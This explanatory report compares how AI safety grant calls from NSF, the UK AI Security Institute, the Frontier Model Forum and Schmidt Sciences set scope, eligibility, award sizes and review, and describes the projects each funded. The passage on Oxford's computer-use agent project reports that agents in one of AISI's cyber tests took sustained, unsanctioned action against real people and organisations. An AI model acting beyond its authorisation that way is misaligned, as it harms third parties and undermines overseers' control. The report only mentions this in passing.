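# How government and industry-consortium funders structure grant calls for AI safety research

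## What a grant call is and who issues them for AI safety

A grant call is a published invitation to apply for research money under stated conditions. US government agencies call the document a solicitation, and foundations tend to call it a request for proposals. The call should tell researchers what the funder wants to pay for, who may apply, how much they may ask for and how the funder will choose.

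Grant calls are one way to fund research on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through malfunction, misuse or the pursuit of goals nobody intended. A company can also hire its own safety researchers, and a foundation can give money directly to a group it already knows, but a call lets researchers the funder doesn't know apply. Since 2023, a US science agency, a research institute inside the UK government, an association of AI developers and a private foundation have all issued calls for work on AI safety.

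### How a call works

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) published the solicitation *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* on 27 February 2023. It is a good first example because NSF spelled out every step, including who may commit the money.

A call's scope defines which research topics are eligible. NSF wanted research on systems with machine-learning components whose safety the researchers could support with rigorous evidence. Funders often list exclusions separately, because a vague call attracts proposals they don't want to fund. NSF's exclusions included research on securing such systems against adversaries, which many people would consider safety research.

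Apart from its scope, a call has eligibility rules that set which people and organisations may apply. NSF limited its call to US universities and colleges and to US non-profits with a research or educational role, and let each researcher join only one proposal per deadline.

A grant call also sets the size of awards. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years on about nine awards a year. It offered up to $800,000 over up to three years for smaller projects, and up to $1.5 million over up to four years for larger ones. These ceilings also affect who applies. A project with $800,000 over three years has about $267,000 a year, which can support a small university group but not a large engineering team.

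Applicants had almost three months before the first deadline. They wrote a project description of up to 15 pages, with four required sections on the system's components, the rationale, the safety plan and the validation. NSF would return a proposal without review if any of these sections was missing.

The proposals then went to merit review, in which experts assess them against published criteria before the funder decides. At NSF a programme officer, a scientist, engineer or educator on the staff, picks the reviewers, usually three to ten people from outside the agency. They judge every proposal on its potential to advance knowledge ("intellectual merit") and benefit society ("broader impacts"). For this call NSF added criteria matching the four compulsory sections. The reviewers only advise. The programme officer makes a recommendation, a division director acts on it, and a grants officer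 in another part of the agency then checks the business side. Only the grants officer can commit NSF's money. The agency tries to answer applicants within six months and sends them the reviews word for word, without the reviewers' names.

Winners also have to meet conditions. The principal investigator, the researcher who leads a funded project and answers for it, had to attend a yearly meeting with the other winners and credit the funders in publications. Reporting requirements last the longest. NSF requires a report each year, at least 90 days before the budget period ends, and a final report within 120 days of the grant's expiry, along with a short account for the general public. If a report is missing, NSF delays further payments and any pending proposals from the same investigators.

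Other funders arrange these steps differently. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page describes a two-stage process for the Challenge Fund, one of the British programmes. Researchers first sent in an expression of interest, a short application that the institute used to decide who could submit a full one. This selection took two to four weeks. Shortlisted applicants then typically spent two weeks working on the full application with a staff member, and the institute took up to four more weeks to decide. The whole process took about ten weeks at most, compared with NSF's six months. The institute then paid monthly in arrears, after the researchers had reported on their milestones, and considered paying in advance only in exceptional cases.

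Most funders also answer questions while a call is open. For the AI Safety Fund's *Biosecurity AI Research* (2024), applicants had one week to send questions, and the fund scheduled its answers for two weeks after that, six weeks before proposals were due. Everyone can read the answers, and a single one can settle whether a borderline project is in scope.

### The four funders

NSF is the main US federal agency for basic research and education across the sciences. It has no AI models to test or products to protect, and it usually invites proposals from universities and has outside experts rank them. Two philanthropic organisations, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, helped fund its safety programme as partners, but NSF ran the review and made the award decisions while they observed.

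The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a government research body that tests advanced AI systems and advises on policy. It therefore has research needs of its own, and says that work it funds may feed into its model testing. When AISI issued its calls, it was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that responsibility for the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, and that other departments would take over the rest of the ministry's work. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million in October.

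The Frontier Model Forum is an association of AI developers whose founding members are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the fund dates from October 2023 and holds more than $10 million from those four companies and several philanthropic donors. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund at first. The Forum has managed it directly since Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, so an association of AI companies is now in charge of grants for research on the risks of AI companies' products.

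Schmidt Sciences is the science foundation of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt. It is a philanthropy, not a government body or an industry consortium, but it belongs in the comparison because it helps pay for the consortium programmes. It donates to the AI Safety Fund, and the AI Security Institute's page for *The Alignment Project* lists it as a backer alongside OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and several public bodies. (Alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend.) In 2026 it also joined Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency in a call on the risks of many AI agents interacting. It also runs a larger programme of its own, the Science of Trustworthy AI.

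### The calls at a glance

| Call | Year opened | Total money | Award size | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF: Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 2023 | $20 million | Up to $1.5 million | Archived |
| AISI: Systemic Safety Grants | 2024 | £4 million (first phase) | Up to £200,000 | Closed |
| AI Safety Fund: biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI agents | 2024 | Over $10 million (whole fund) | Up to $600,000 | Closed |
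| AISI: Challenge Fund | 2025 | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 | Closed |
| AISI and partners: Alignment Project | 2025 | Over £27 million | £50,000 to £1 million | Closed |
| Schmidt Sciences: Science of Trustworthy AI | 2026 | No total in the call | Up to $5 million or more | Closed |
| Schmidt Sciences and partners: multi-agent safety | 2026 | Up to $10 million | Up to $1 million | Closed |

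The totals are not strictly comparable. The £5 million for the Challenge Fund is the budget the UK government announced at launch, while the £27 million for the Alignment Project is what the funders awarded in its first round. The AI Safety Fund's figure also includes an earlier round of grants made without an open call.

Nobody can apply to any of these now. The Challenge Fund closed on 1 August 2025, according to the notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the UK government's register of public contracts, although AISI's grants page still described it as if it were open in May 2026. The institute expects to run more academic grant programmes, but probably nothing like the Alignment Project in 2026. The Frontier Model Forum plans to spend the rest of its fund on narrowly scoped projects. The first Schmidt call closed on 17 May and the joint one on 9 August, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's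 *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*.

### Broad scope, narrow scope and three ways to target

A call is broad if good work from most of a field could win funding, and narrow if only work on a named question or risk could. The Challenge Fund was broad because AISI named four priority areas but also welcomed other topics relevant to safe and secure AI. The AI Safety Fund's biosecurity call was narrow because projects had to concern frontier models, or tools related to them, in biological settings. NSF's call is harder to classify because it was broad in subject but fairly narrow in method. NSF would consider systems in medicine, finance, criminal justice and many other areas, but it required a particular kind of evidence.

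Targeting means writing or running a call so that the money goes to a particular research question or gap. A call with a broad scope can still be targeted, because the scope text is only one of the places where a funder can do this. Funders target calls in at least three ways.

A funder can target a call through its scope text by listing what it will not consider. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the text of the joint 2026 call, ends with ten exclusions. They include safety research on single agents, purely philosophical or policy contributions, and studies of toy systems. Work whose main result is a more capable system is also excluded "regardless of framing", a phrase evidently aimed at applicants who add a paragraph about safety to a project they already wanted to do. This is the most transparent way to target a call, because researchers can quickly see that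 a project is ineligible and work on something else. But the funder has to know in advance where the research gap is, and if it guesses wrong, the people who could have corrected it will not have applied.

A funder can use its review criteria to admit a wider range of proposals and then rank them by how well they serve its purpose. In its Science of Trustworthy AI call, Schmidt Sciences put "Research Agenda Fit" first among six considerations, ahead of scientific quality. It told applicants they need not match any listed question word for word but should engage with the intention behind the questions. AISI asked Challenge Fund applicants for research that would not happen without the grant, a requirement known as additionality. Such criteria leave room for ideas the funder had not thought of. They also depend on reviewers interpreting "fit" as the funder does, and applicants cannot tell beforehand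 how much weight it will carry against, say, the strength of the team.

A funder's staff can steer money after applications arrive by selecting or reshaping proposals. The AI Security Institute (AISI) received over 300 applications for its Systemic Safety Grants. More than 150 outside reviewers cut these to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI chose the final 20. In the Challenge Fund, AISI staff were involved earlier. Each shortlisted applicant refined the proposal with a "research sponsor" from AISI before the final assessment, so a project could move towards the institute's interests without any change to the call. Some grants involve no open competition. The AI Safety Fund's first grants went to researchers it had solicited, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* (2024).

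Staff judgement is the most flexible of the three and the hardest to check from outside. Unlike exclusions, which anyone can read before the deadline, staff preferences show up only in the list of winners, if at all. Like staff at AISI and the Forum, NSF's programme officers have considerable discretion, since they choose the reviewers and write the recommendation. However, NSF's call made no provision for staff to rework proposals with the applicants.

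So a funder may steer research quite firmly even when its call is broadly worded, and two funders with similar wording may run very different competitions. This affects how broad a call should be, which is what the four funders disagree about most visibly. A narrow call suits a funder that is confident it knows which research is missing, and a broad one suits a funder that expects researchers to know better, but either funder can change course later through its criteria and staff.

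They also differ in who may apply and on what terms. NSF limited its grants to US institutions, while Schmidt Sciences accepts applications from anywhere. Schmidt Sciences caps indirect costs, the share of a grant that pays for a host institution's buildings and administration, at 10%. The AI Safety Fund has been willing to fund independent researchers and mission-driven companies, which NSF's rules excluded.

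The remaining disagreement is over how much public rules constrain a government funder. NSF has to apply the same two general criteria to every proposal and attach federal purchasing rules to its grants. Schmidt Sciences can openly put its own agenda first. AISI is also a public body, yet it made the final choice of projects itself, which suggests that government status alone does not determine how narrowly a funder can target its grants.

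## Safety as a guarantee to be demonstrated: the US National Science Foundation programme

NSF built its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme around the evidence that researchers would have to produce. It defined a learning-enabled system as any system with machine-learning components, such as a car that recognises pedestrians with a neural network, or hospital software that predicts which patients will get worse. It wanted developers to say precisely what safe behaviour is and then demonstrate that their systems behave that way.

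### The case for guarantees

Developers usually evaluate a machine-learning model on a fixed test set, a collection of examples held back from training, and report how many it gets right. NSF objected that this score covers only the conditions in the test set. A driving system may do very well on pictures of ordinary streets without ever being tested on a flooded one, so its score does not show how it will behave there. Unusual conditions like this often matter most in high-stakes uses.

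NSF conceded that proving a system safe for every possible input "may be difficult, if not impossible". It asked researchers instead to assume a realistic but pessimistic operating environment, generate test data from it systematically, and establish their guarantees relative to that environment. Since nobody can foresee every hazard, researchers should also improve methods for monitoring systems in use. NSF added that some cases might require researchers to inspect a model's internal logic, because tests of inputs and outputs alone could miss unexpected behaviour.

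The guarantee also had to be "end-to-end", which normally means it covers the whole system. A pedestrian detector with a known error rate doesn't make a car safe if the brakes respond too late.

In an interview with Federal News Network, Michael Littman, who directed NSF's Division of Information and Intelligent Systems, compared the programme's aim to the safety engineering of bridges and aeroplanes. He said software that learns is harder in one respect, because it must stay safe while it adapts to new data.

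NSF's view of unsafe behaviour was broad enough that, on paper, the programme covered systems from power grids to chatbots. It included crashes, wrong predictions and silent failures, such as a model giving high-confidence predictions on data unlike its training data. It also included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to a textbook description of an alignment failure.

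There is a good case for this approach because a precise safety claim can be proved false, so other researchers can check it and build on it, which they can't do with a general assurance that a system is reliable. In February 2025 the programme's investigators met other safety researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. In their workshop report, *Science of Safe AI*, Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) argue that companies give safety a lower priority because it is hard to make money from, and that this makes it a particularly worthwhile subject for government-funded academic research.

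A safety guarantee is only as good as its assumptions, as Alur and colleagues acknowledge. Proofs that cover the worst case are hard to extend to large systems. Probabilistic guarantees are more practical, but they rest on assumptions about the system's inputs that may not hold in practice. Engineers who exaggerate the worst case can also make a system so cautious that it becomes less safe, like a car that brakes hard at every shadow. NSF responded by requiring researchers to write down their assumptions. This lets others criticise a bad assumption, but it does not correct one that everybody shares.

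### What every proposal had to contain

NSF set six requirements. They are easier to follow with an example, so suppose that a team wants to study a delivery robot that steers by camera. The team would have to:

1. Discuss the learned components and explain why they are appropriate, for instance why the robot needs a neural network to interpret the camera images.
2. State in plain English what safety means for the whole system, in mathematical terms (with error bounds) or in empirical ones. The team might promise that the robot will hit a person less than once in a given number of kilometres.
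3. Justify why that property is critical to the system.
4. Identify the environmental assumptions behind it, such as dry pavements and daylight.
5. Provide techniques, at least partly automated or interactive, for establishing how far the robot has the property.
6. Validate those techniques through rigorous simulation, prototyping and integration with an actual system, which could be a scaled-down one.

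The four compulsory sections of the project description followed this list. "Components" covered the first requirement, "Rationale" the definition of safety and why it mattered, "Safety Plan" the assumptions and techniques, and "Validation" the tests. The rule required only that all four sections be present, so a weak safety plan under the right heading would still reach the reviewers.

Every applicant had to follow this outline, so specialists in medical software and in drones had to answer the same questions. An applicant with a promising idea but no definition of safety could not complete two of the four sections.

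Still, NSF left some room to interpret "end-to-end", and its reviewers evidently accepted one project's own reading of the term. For *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, Mallon (2023) interviewed Nikolai Matni, a robotics researcher at the University of Pennsylvania who won one of the first grants with his colleague George Pappas. Matni said that their project applied "end-to-end" to the whole process of designing and deploying a system, rather than to the full system itself. In that process, a robot collects data on surprises in the field, and the researchers use the data in the next design.

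### What NSF ruled out

Four kinds of research were out of scope.

The programme excluded projects that applied existing machine-learning methods without addressing safety characteristics such as robustness, uncertainty or rare extreme outcomes. For example, a project that only used a standard image classifier on a new type of medical scan would not have qualified.

NSF also excluded work on learning-enabled systems that did not focus on their safety. This ruled out most general machine-learning research, for which NSF had other programmes.

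NSF also excluded projects that would increase safety mainly as a by-product of better scores on standard measures such as accuracy. This is probably the most useful of the four exclusions. A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, so nearly any improvement to a model can pass for a safety improvement. Without this rule, NSF could have spent much of the budget on making systems more capable. Schmidt Sciences later addressed the same problem by excluding capability work from its multi-agent call.

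The last exclusion was research on securing systems against adversaries, including work on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a language model's safeguards), data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) and the theft of models or private data. A project with "adversarial" in its title could still be funded. A University of Virginia team won a grant to generate rare but realistic traffic scenarios that make self-driving software fail. The scenarios are adversarial in the sense that an algorithm searches for the worst ones, but no attacker is involved.

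NSF gave no reason for this exclusion in the call, though its separate programme for cybersecurity research may explain it. The division makes sense for a warehouse robot, where the main dangers are accidents, but it fits chatbots badly because much of the harm they can do involves users trying to break the safeguards. The programme's own investigators do not seem to have found the division natural either. At the 2025 workshop, one of four working groups discussed attacks and defences, and Alur and colleagues list safety with respect to adversaries as one of three basic types of safety, alongside safety with respect to a system's states and the people who interact with it.

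### The money and the private partners

NSF offered Foundation grants of up to $800,000 and Synergy grants of $800,001 to $1.5 million. It planned to fund up to five Foundation projects and up to four Synergy projects in each round. If every project had received the maximum, a round would have cost $10 million, half of the $20 million budget. Synergy teams had to plan experiments on an actual learning-enabled system, not just in simulation, or NSF would return the proposal without reviewing it.

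Part of the money was private. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, a quarter of the planned total, and classed it under potential risks from advanced AI. The other partner, Good Ventures, is the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It has long funded grants that Open Philanthropy recommends.

The partners observed the review but had very little power over the choice of projects. They could read the panel summaries and the reviews with the reviewers' names removed, and would later receive information from the winners' annual and final reports. NSF also barred the partners' employees from any part in a proposal, including unpaid collaboration and letters of support.

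This arrangement let NSF fund more research without letting a donor pick the winners. It gave the donor access to NSF's reviewers and to engineering departments that might never have applied to a philanthropy concerned with advanced AI. But any influence the partners had must have come mostly through the text of the call, which NSF described as building on the joint goals of all three organisations. Once NSF had published the call, the partners had no formal way to change course if the winning projects did not closely match their concerns.

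### What NSF funded

On 31 October 2023, NSF announced the first round of awards, which gave 11 projects a total of $10.9 million, an average of about $990,000 each. NSF funded two more projects than planned and went slightly over budget. It did not sort the projects by topic, but its short published summaries contain enough detail to sort them roughly.

| Main topic | Projects | Institutions and subjects |
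|---|---|---|
| Control of physical systems | 6 | Princeton (a supervisor that intervenes when a robot is about to do something unsafe); Virginia Tech and UC Berkeley (power systems); Illinois and South Carolina (autonomous systems that adapt to unexpected obstacles); Pennsylvania and UC Berkeley (linking design to deployment); Virginia (stress tests for self-driving software); Nebraska and Augusta (safety assessment of autonomous systems) |
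| Reinforcement learning | 2 | Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State; Pennsylvania |
| Language models and other generative AI | 2 | Harvard; UCLA and Illinois |
| General machine learning | 1 | Wisconsin-Madison (detecting unfamiliar data) |

Some of these could go in another row. For example, the Pennsylvania project on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, includes robotics researchers, and the method is a common way to train robots. Counting that project, seven of the 11 are clearly connected to physical machines. None is mainly about medicine, criminal justice or finance, although NSF had named all three as suitable areas.

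The physical projects show what a guarantee looks like in practice. Tucker, writing for the University of Illinois, describes a design in which high-performance learned components run the system and hand control to more dependable ones when safety requires it. Engineers then need to prove only that the handover happens in time and the fallback works, not that the learned components are always right. Matni and Pappas planned to test their methods on a four-legged robot in a search-and-rescue scenario with unpredictable terrain and weather. They also aimed to develop a theory of which data is most useful for safety. Matni told Mallon that a robot learns much more from one slip on a patch of oil than from hours of walking on flat ground.

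The teams working on generative AI promised similar assurances for very different systems. The Harvard team set out to develop checks and fail-safes for tools like ChatGPT, with theoretical assurance that a system would not stray from its intended behaviour. The researchers at UCLA and Illinois planned to design algorithms that verify and enforce safety constraints on systems that generate sequences.

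NSF made further awards after the second deadline, in January 2024. It had told applicants to begin their titles with "SLES", so these grants can be identified in award records. CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* records a Georgia Tech grant running from October 2024 to September 2027. The team combines control theory, multi-agent autonomy and formal methods (techniques for proving mathematically that a system meets its specification). In slides of the same title, Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis (2025) planned to test the results with robotic cars in a scale model of a city and with a virtual-reality driving simulator. Another record, CPS-VO's *Whitebox Testing, Debugging, and Repairing for Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles*, concerns self-driving cars and delivery drones. This project must come from the second round, since it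 was not among the 11 projects of 2023.

The two vehicle projects do not show that the second round focused on vehicles, because CPS-VO is a website for researchers on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical machinery, and would be expected to list such grants. Alur and colleagues provide better evidence on the programme as a whole, reporting that most of the investigators from the two rounds come from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods.

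A project's label can also be narrower than its research. *Safe Learning-enable System for Autonomous Vehicle* (Peng, Shi and Yang) describes a University of Delaware project that is probably another second-round award. Its stated subject is safe driving, from the learned model down to the hardware, but several of its publications study image-recognition models in general, including whether a model reaches the right answer for the right reason.

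### Did the specification requirement favour robotics?

It probably did, because control engineers already had a definition of safety in the form NSF asked for. They define a set of safe states and try to show that a system that starts in the set never leaves it. For a drone that must not hit the ceiling, let h(t) be its height at time t and c the ceiling's height. The safety property is that if h(0) < c, then h(t) < c at every later time. The engineers can then state their assumptions, such as how strong a gust of wind or how large a sensor error can be, and work out whether the property holds.

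Chatbot safety can't be defined by a physical measurement such as height, because whether an answer is harmful depends on who asked for it and what they will do with it. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that safety is less well defined for chatbots and for systems that advise doctors, and that strong formal bounds on the behaviour of language models are difficult to achieve in practice. Validation was also easier for roboticists, because NSF accepted scaled-down systems and a small robotic car is a familiar stand-in for a full-sized one. How well a small language model stands in for a large one is still a research question.

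However, other factors may explain which projects won. NSF allowed proposals to define safety empirically instead of mathematically, and explicitly included general-purpose learning systems that others might later apply in many fields. The two generative AI projects show that such proposals could win. The programme may also have leaned towards robotics from the start. Alur and colleagues call the safety of autonomous control and robotics the programme's "catalyst". If so, the requirement reflected NSF's existing interests as much as it influenced which projects won. In September 2022, five months before the call, NSF held a workshop on safety and trust in AI at which formal methods were a prominent theme, according to CPS-VO's *2022 NSF SafeTAI Workshop* (2022). There is no documented link between the workshop and the call, but the workshop suggests which researchers NSF was already talking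 to.

Timing also matters, because the first deadline came six months after the release of ChatGPT, when far more academics had robots to test than had plans for research on language-model safety. We can't tell from the list of winners whether language-model researchers applied and lost or never applied. We would need to know the topics of the rejected proposals.

The evidence that the requirement favoured formal methods is weaker. Only three of the 11 project descriptions from 2023 mention formal methods or verification. The others rely more on monitoring, statistics and stress tests, all of which NSF had invited. So the requirement seems to have helped researchers who study machines with measurable states, whether or not they prove theorems about those machines.

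This was a reasonable outcome for NSF, since power grids and self-driving cars need safety research and a public science agency has no duty to concentrate on chatbots. The programme was a more speculative investment for a donor worried about advanced AI, because most of the first-round money went to systems quite unlike the ones that had prompted the concern. Some of the methods, such as handing control to a trusted fallback, may still apply to advanced AI.

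### After the second round

The organisers of the 2025 workshop tried to broaden the field by inviting specialists in machine-learning theory and natural language processing to join the programme's investigators. Alur and colleagues argue that a research programme focused on AI safety would bring these communities together.

NSF lists Safe Learning-Enabled Systems as archived and gives no replacement on the programme's page. Some other archived calls, such as *Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE): Core Programs, Large Projects*, link to the solicitation that superseded them. This suggests that the safety call has no direct successor, though NSF could have started something similar under another name. Littman described a standing programme called Robust Intelligence, which covers the power and limits of the core algorithms behind AI. A safety researcher could apply to a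 general programme of that kind, but the proposal would compete with the rest of AI research, and reviewers would have no instruction to look for a safety plan.

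## Safety as the resilience of society: the UK Systemic Safety Grants

NSF paid researchers to show that a particular system behaves safely. AISI's first grant programme, the Systemic Safety Grants, focused instead on protecting the social systems and infrastructure that adopt AI, such as hospitals, banks, courts and power grids. AISI calls this systemic AI safety, as distinct from making a model itself safe.

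### The case for looking beyond the model

The government announced the programme in May 2024, when AISI was six months old. Until then, the institute had mostly studied how people could misuse AI models and how the models could cause harm by accident. It argued in the UK government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) that the risks from models also depend on "the systems and infrastructure in which they operate". It wanted to start a research programme on these before companies released more advanced models.

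AISI's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* uses AI-generated misinformation to explain which projects qualify. AISI would consider a team looking for ways to help people trust genuine content even though AI output is often unreliable, but not a team training a model further so that its answers are more often true.

Model testing and systemic research can support each other. AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* gives the example of cyber-attacks. Model testers find out how much a model helps an attacker, while systemic researchers find out how vulnerable critical infrastructure is to the attack and how to protect it, perhaps with AI.

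Governments have good reasons to fund this. A hospital with good checks on AI advice is better protected whichever model it uses, whereas making one company's model safer doesn't make a competitor's safer. A government also has more control over hospitals than over AI companies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. The British government does, however, run or regulate most of the services that AISI was worried about.

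Systemic research also requires knowledge that AI researchers don't usually have. A machine-learning specialist can measure how often a chatbot gives wrong medical advice but may not know who in a hospital would notice the mistake. AISI therefore invited researchers from any field and particularly valued teams that combined people from academia, industry and civil society.

By the time applications opened in October 2024, Britain had a new government, which stressed an economic argument. In the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said his focus was on "speeding up the adoption of AI" and that the grants would help by building public trust. This is a slightly awkward reason to fund safety research, since a study might conclude that a court or hospital should not adopt AI. But AISI asked for proposals that were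 innovative, relevant, feasible and actionable, and did not ask applicants to promote adoption.

### What was in scope

AISI described the programme's scope as "deliberately broad" in its question-and-answer document, *Systemic AI Safety Grants*. Researchers could study how frontier AI might make parts of society vulnerable, collect the data needed to address this, or propose and test remedies.

AISI published 15 example areas. Ten were sectors, from education and finance to emergency services and the supply of food, water and energy. The other five cut across sectors and included better ways for insurers to price AI risks, identifiers for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision) and contingency plans for when an AI system that many people rely on suddenly stops working. AISI also encouraged researchers to apply with other problems.

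AISI also worked through one sample problem, people's reliance on chatbots for legal and medical advice. It noted that public bodies lacked information on how much people use chatbots this way and had no standard measure of how much reliance is appropriate. So a project could be in scope even if it produced only the measurements regulators would need before acting.

The only firm exclusion was work on the models themselves. AISI was more interested in what might happen within two to five years than in highly advanced capabilities that might take much longer to develop. NSF, by comparison, had four exclusions and a compulsory outline for every proposal.

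### The money and the partners

The UK government promised up to £8.5 million in total at the AI Seoul Summit, according to its announcement, *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. The first phase was worth £4 million, enough for 20 grants at the maximum of £200,000. NSF's smaller grants provided roughly as much per year but could run for three years, while AISI's lasted 12 months, long enough for little more than a pilot study or a prototype. AISI called its awards seed grants and planned larger ones for later rounds.

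The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which mainly supports university research, and Innovate UK, which supports businesses, ran the peer review and award process for AISI. Both are national funding bodies within UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). AISI was new and had never delivered a grant scheme, so this arrangement let it use an established system for handling proposals.

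A UK organisation had to lead each project. According to *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a notice from C2D3, a data-science centre at Cambridge, winners could get computing resources if they needed them and contact with experts on AI and particular sectors. They kept the rights to their results but had to release any software under an open-source licence, which should make the software easier for government departments to use.

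### How AISI chose 20 projects

Researchers had six weeks to apply, until 26 November 2024, and at this stage they needed only a rough budget.

UKRI recruited reviewers through an open online survey while the call was still running. UKRI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme* (2024) asked each reviewer for about three hours between 28 November and 5 December. If all of the roughly 150 reviewers gave three hours, each of the roughly 300 applications got about an hour and a half of review in total, across everyone who read it. That is enough time to remove weak proposals but probably not to rank the middling ones reliably.

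AISI had anticipated this problem and reserved the right to use "partial randomisation", which means choosing some of the shortlist by lot. A lottery is a quick and reasonable way to choose between proposals that reviewers can't tell apart. But AISI did not mention a lottery when it later described the selection, so it may not have used one.

The 82 shortlisted applicants had until 9 January 2025 to send a detailed budget and information on their partners. The expert panel, chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the cyber-security company NCC Group, then assessed the proposals on merit and potential impact.

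AISI made the final choice itself, based on the panel's recommendations and "in line with the programme's objectives". This let it choose a set of projects that worked well together, which is hard to do by simply following a ranking. Suppose the panel's top 20 had included four projects on hospital chatbots and none on courts. A funder that followed the ranking would have to pay for all four, but AISI could fund the best one or two and give the rest of the money to a lower-ranked project on courts. It could also favour research that complemented its own model testing.

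The disadvantage is that rejected applicants can't tell whether their proposal was weak or merely similar to another one. Outsiders can't tell how often AISI departed from the panel's advice, because it announced the winners without the panel's ranking. The winning projects cover many sectors, but this is weak evidence that AISI selected for variety, because a broad call would probably have produced a varied top 20 anyway. AISI also accepted some overlap, since three of the winners study how AI agents compete or cooperate with one another.

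Fewer than one applicant in 15 won a grant. AISI had planned to make its final decisions by mid-January but announced the winners on 3 April.

### What the winners set out to study

AISI's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* gives only titles and short descriptions of themes, but these are enough to show the range.

Alexander Babuta, Ardi Janjeva and Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, are studying disinformation during security incidents. They are concerned that people could use AI-generated content to turn a crisis into public disorder. The project is close to AISI's example of a systemic question because it examines how the public reacts to such content rather than how to stop a model from producing it.

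Gina Neff of Queen Mary University of London leads a project on what people need to be able to do at work to counter systemic risks. It appears to be the project AISI described as developing AI risk training for union workers.

The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, won a grant through its research centre for a project on AI in high-hazard environments. The researchers work for the body that could act on their findings, which suits a programme that wanted governments to use its results quickly.

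Adel Bibi, Philip Torr and Adam Mahdi of the University of Oxford are working on AI agents that operate a computer. They plan to define what safety means for such agents, test them and find ways to certify them. The subject became more urgent in 2026, when AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations.

The roboticist Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang, also at Oxford, are studying how AI should make hard choices. Chang is known for arguing that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good. A standard decision-making system cannot represent this because it scores each option and picks the one with the highest score.

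Universities lead 17 of the 20 projects. The Turing Institute, the Health and Safety Executive and Newtons Tree, a health-technology company, lead the other three. Judging by their titles, about half the projects are mainly technical and the rest deal with workplaces, public services and institutions. None of the titles mentions insurance, biosecurity or the supply of food, water and energy, all of which AISI had suggested.

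One of AISI's aims was to fund groups "we have little awareness of or so far underestimated". It may have succeeded only partly. Oxford leads three of the projects, and the government had named the Turing Institute as a partner when it first announced the programme. But Coventry, Ulster and East Anglia also won grants, and a call aimed at specialists in frontier AI might well have missed them.

### Is everything systemic?

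Almost any study of AI and society could count as systemic. An economist studying job losses, a lawyer studying faked evidence and a teacher studying homework would all have been eligible, so reviewers had to compare proposals with very little in common. A broad scope also leaves less money for each topic. AISI funded one project on AI in judicial decisions, for example, and a single one-year grant is unlikely to settle much about how courts should use AI.

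In practice, AISI was flexible even about excluding work on models. It described the theme of the Hawes and Chang project as improvements to "AI decision theory" that would lead AI systems to make safer choices. It is hard to see why this research on how a model decides qualifies when research on making a model more truthful does not. The Oxford work on agents that operate computers is also a borderline case, although AISI had listed infrastructure for agents among its examples.

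AISI answered that systemic AI safety was an emerging field that somebody first had to map. It wanted academics, entrepreneurs and civil society to identify which problems AI was likely to cause and which deserved attention first. A narrow call would have attracted mostly people who already considered themselves AI safety researchers, and AISI was trying to bring in others.

This is a good argument for a broad first round, but it makes that round's value depend heavily on the next one. AISI accepted this when it set the main success criteria for the first phase, which were to develop a shared understanding of the field and to identify promising directions for larger grants in the second phase.

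### The second phase

AISI does not appear to have run a second phase. The government had said it would make the rest of the £8.5 million, about £4.5 million, available as further phases opened. But by late October 2026 AISI had published only two posts about the programme on its blog, one opening the call and one announcing the winners.

A change of priorities may be part of the reason. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the institute's mandate narrowed towards national security and that its change of name in February 2025 removed civil society concerns from its scope. The timing fits, but AISI still announced grants on trade unions and local government seven weeks after the change. Its staff also continued to study AI's effects on society, including how chatbots inform voters and how much AI raises workers' productivity. In May 2026 it agreed to work with Microsoft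 on research into societal resilience, among other things. So AISI seems to have continued working on the subject after giving up the grant programme. Its main work is still on the models, though, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe its operating model as revolving around access to the most advanced models before release.

Another possibility is that a newer programme took the second phase's place. AISI opened the Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025, partly out of concern about the disruption AI could cause in financial markets, healthcare and energy grids. But AISI announced the systemic winners four weeks later, so it can't have used their findings to design the fund.

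The 12-month grants should have ended by about spring 2026. AISI's blog has no joint account of what the 20 projects found. The teams may well have published their own papers, since the grant terms required them to make every reasonable effort to share their results. But AISI mainly wanted to learn from the first phase which risks deserve larger grants, and someone would still have to work that out from separate papers on 20 subjects.

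## Open scope with published priorities: the UK Challenge Fund and Alignment Project

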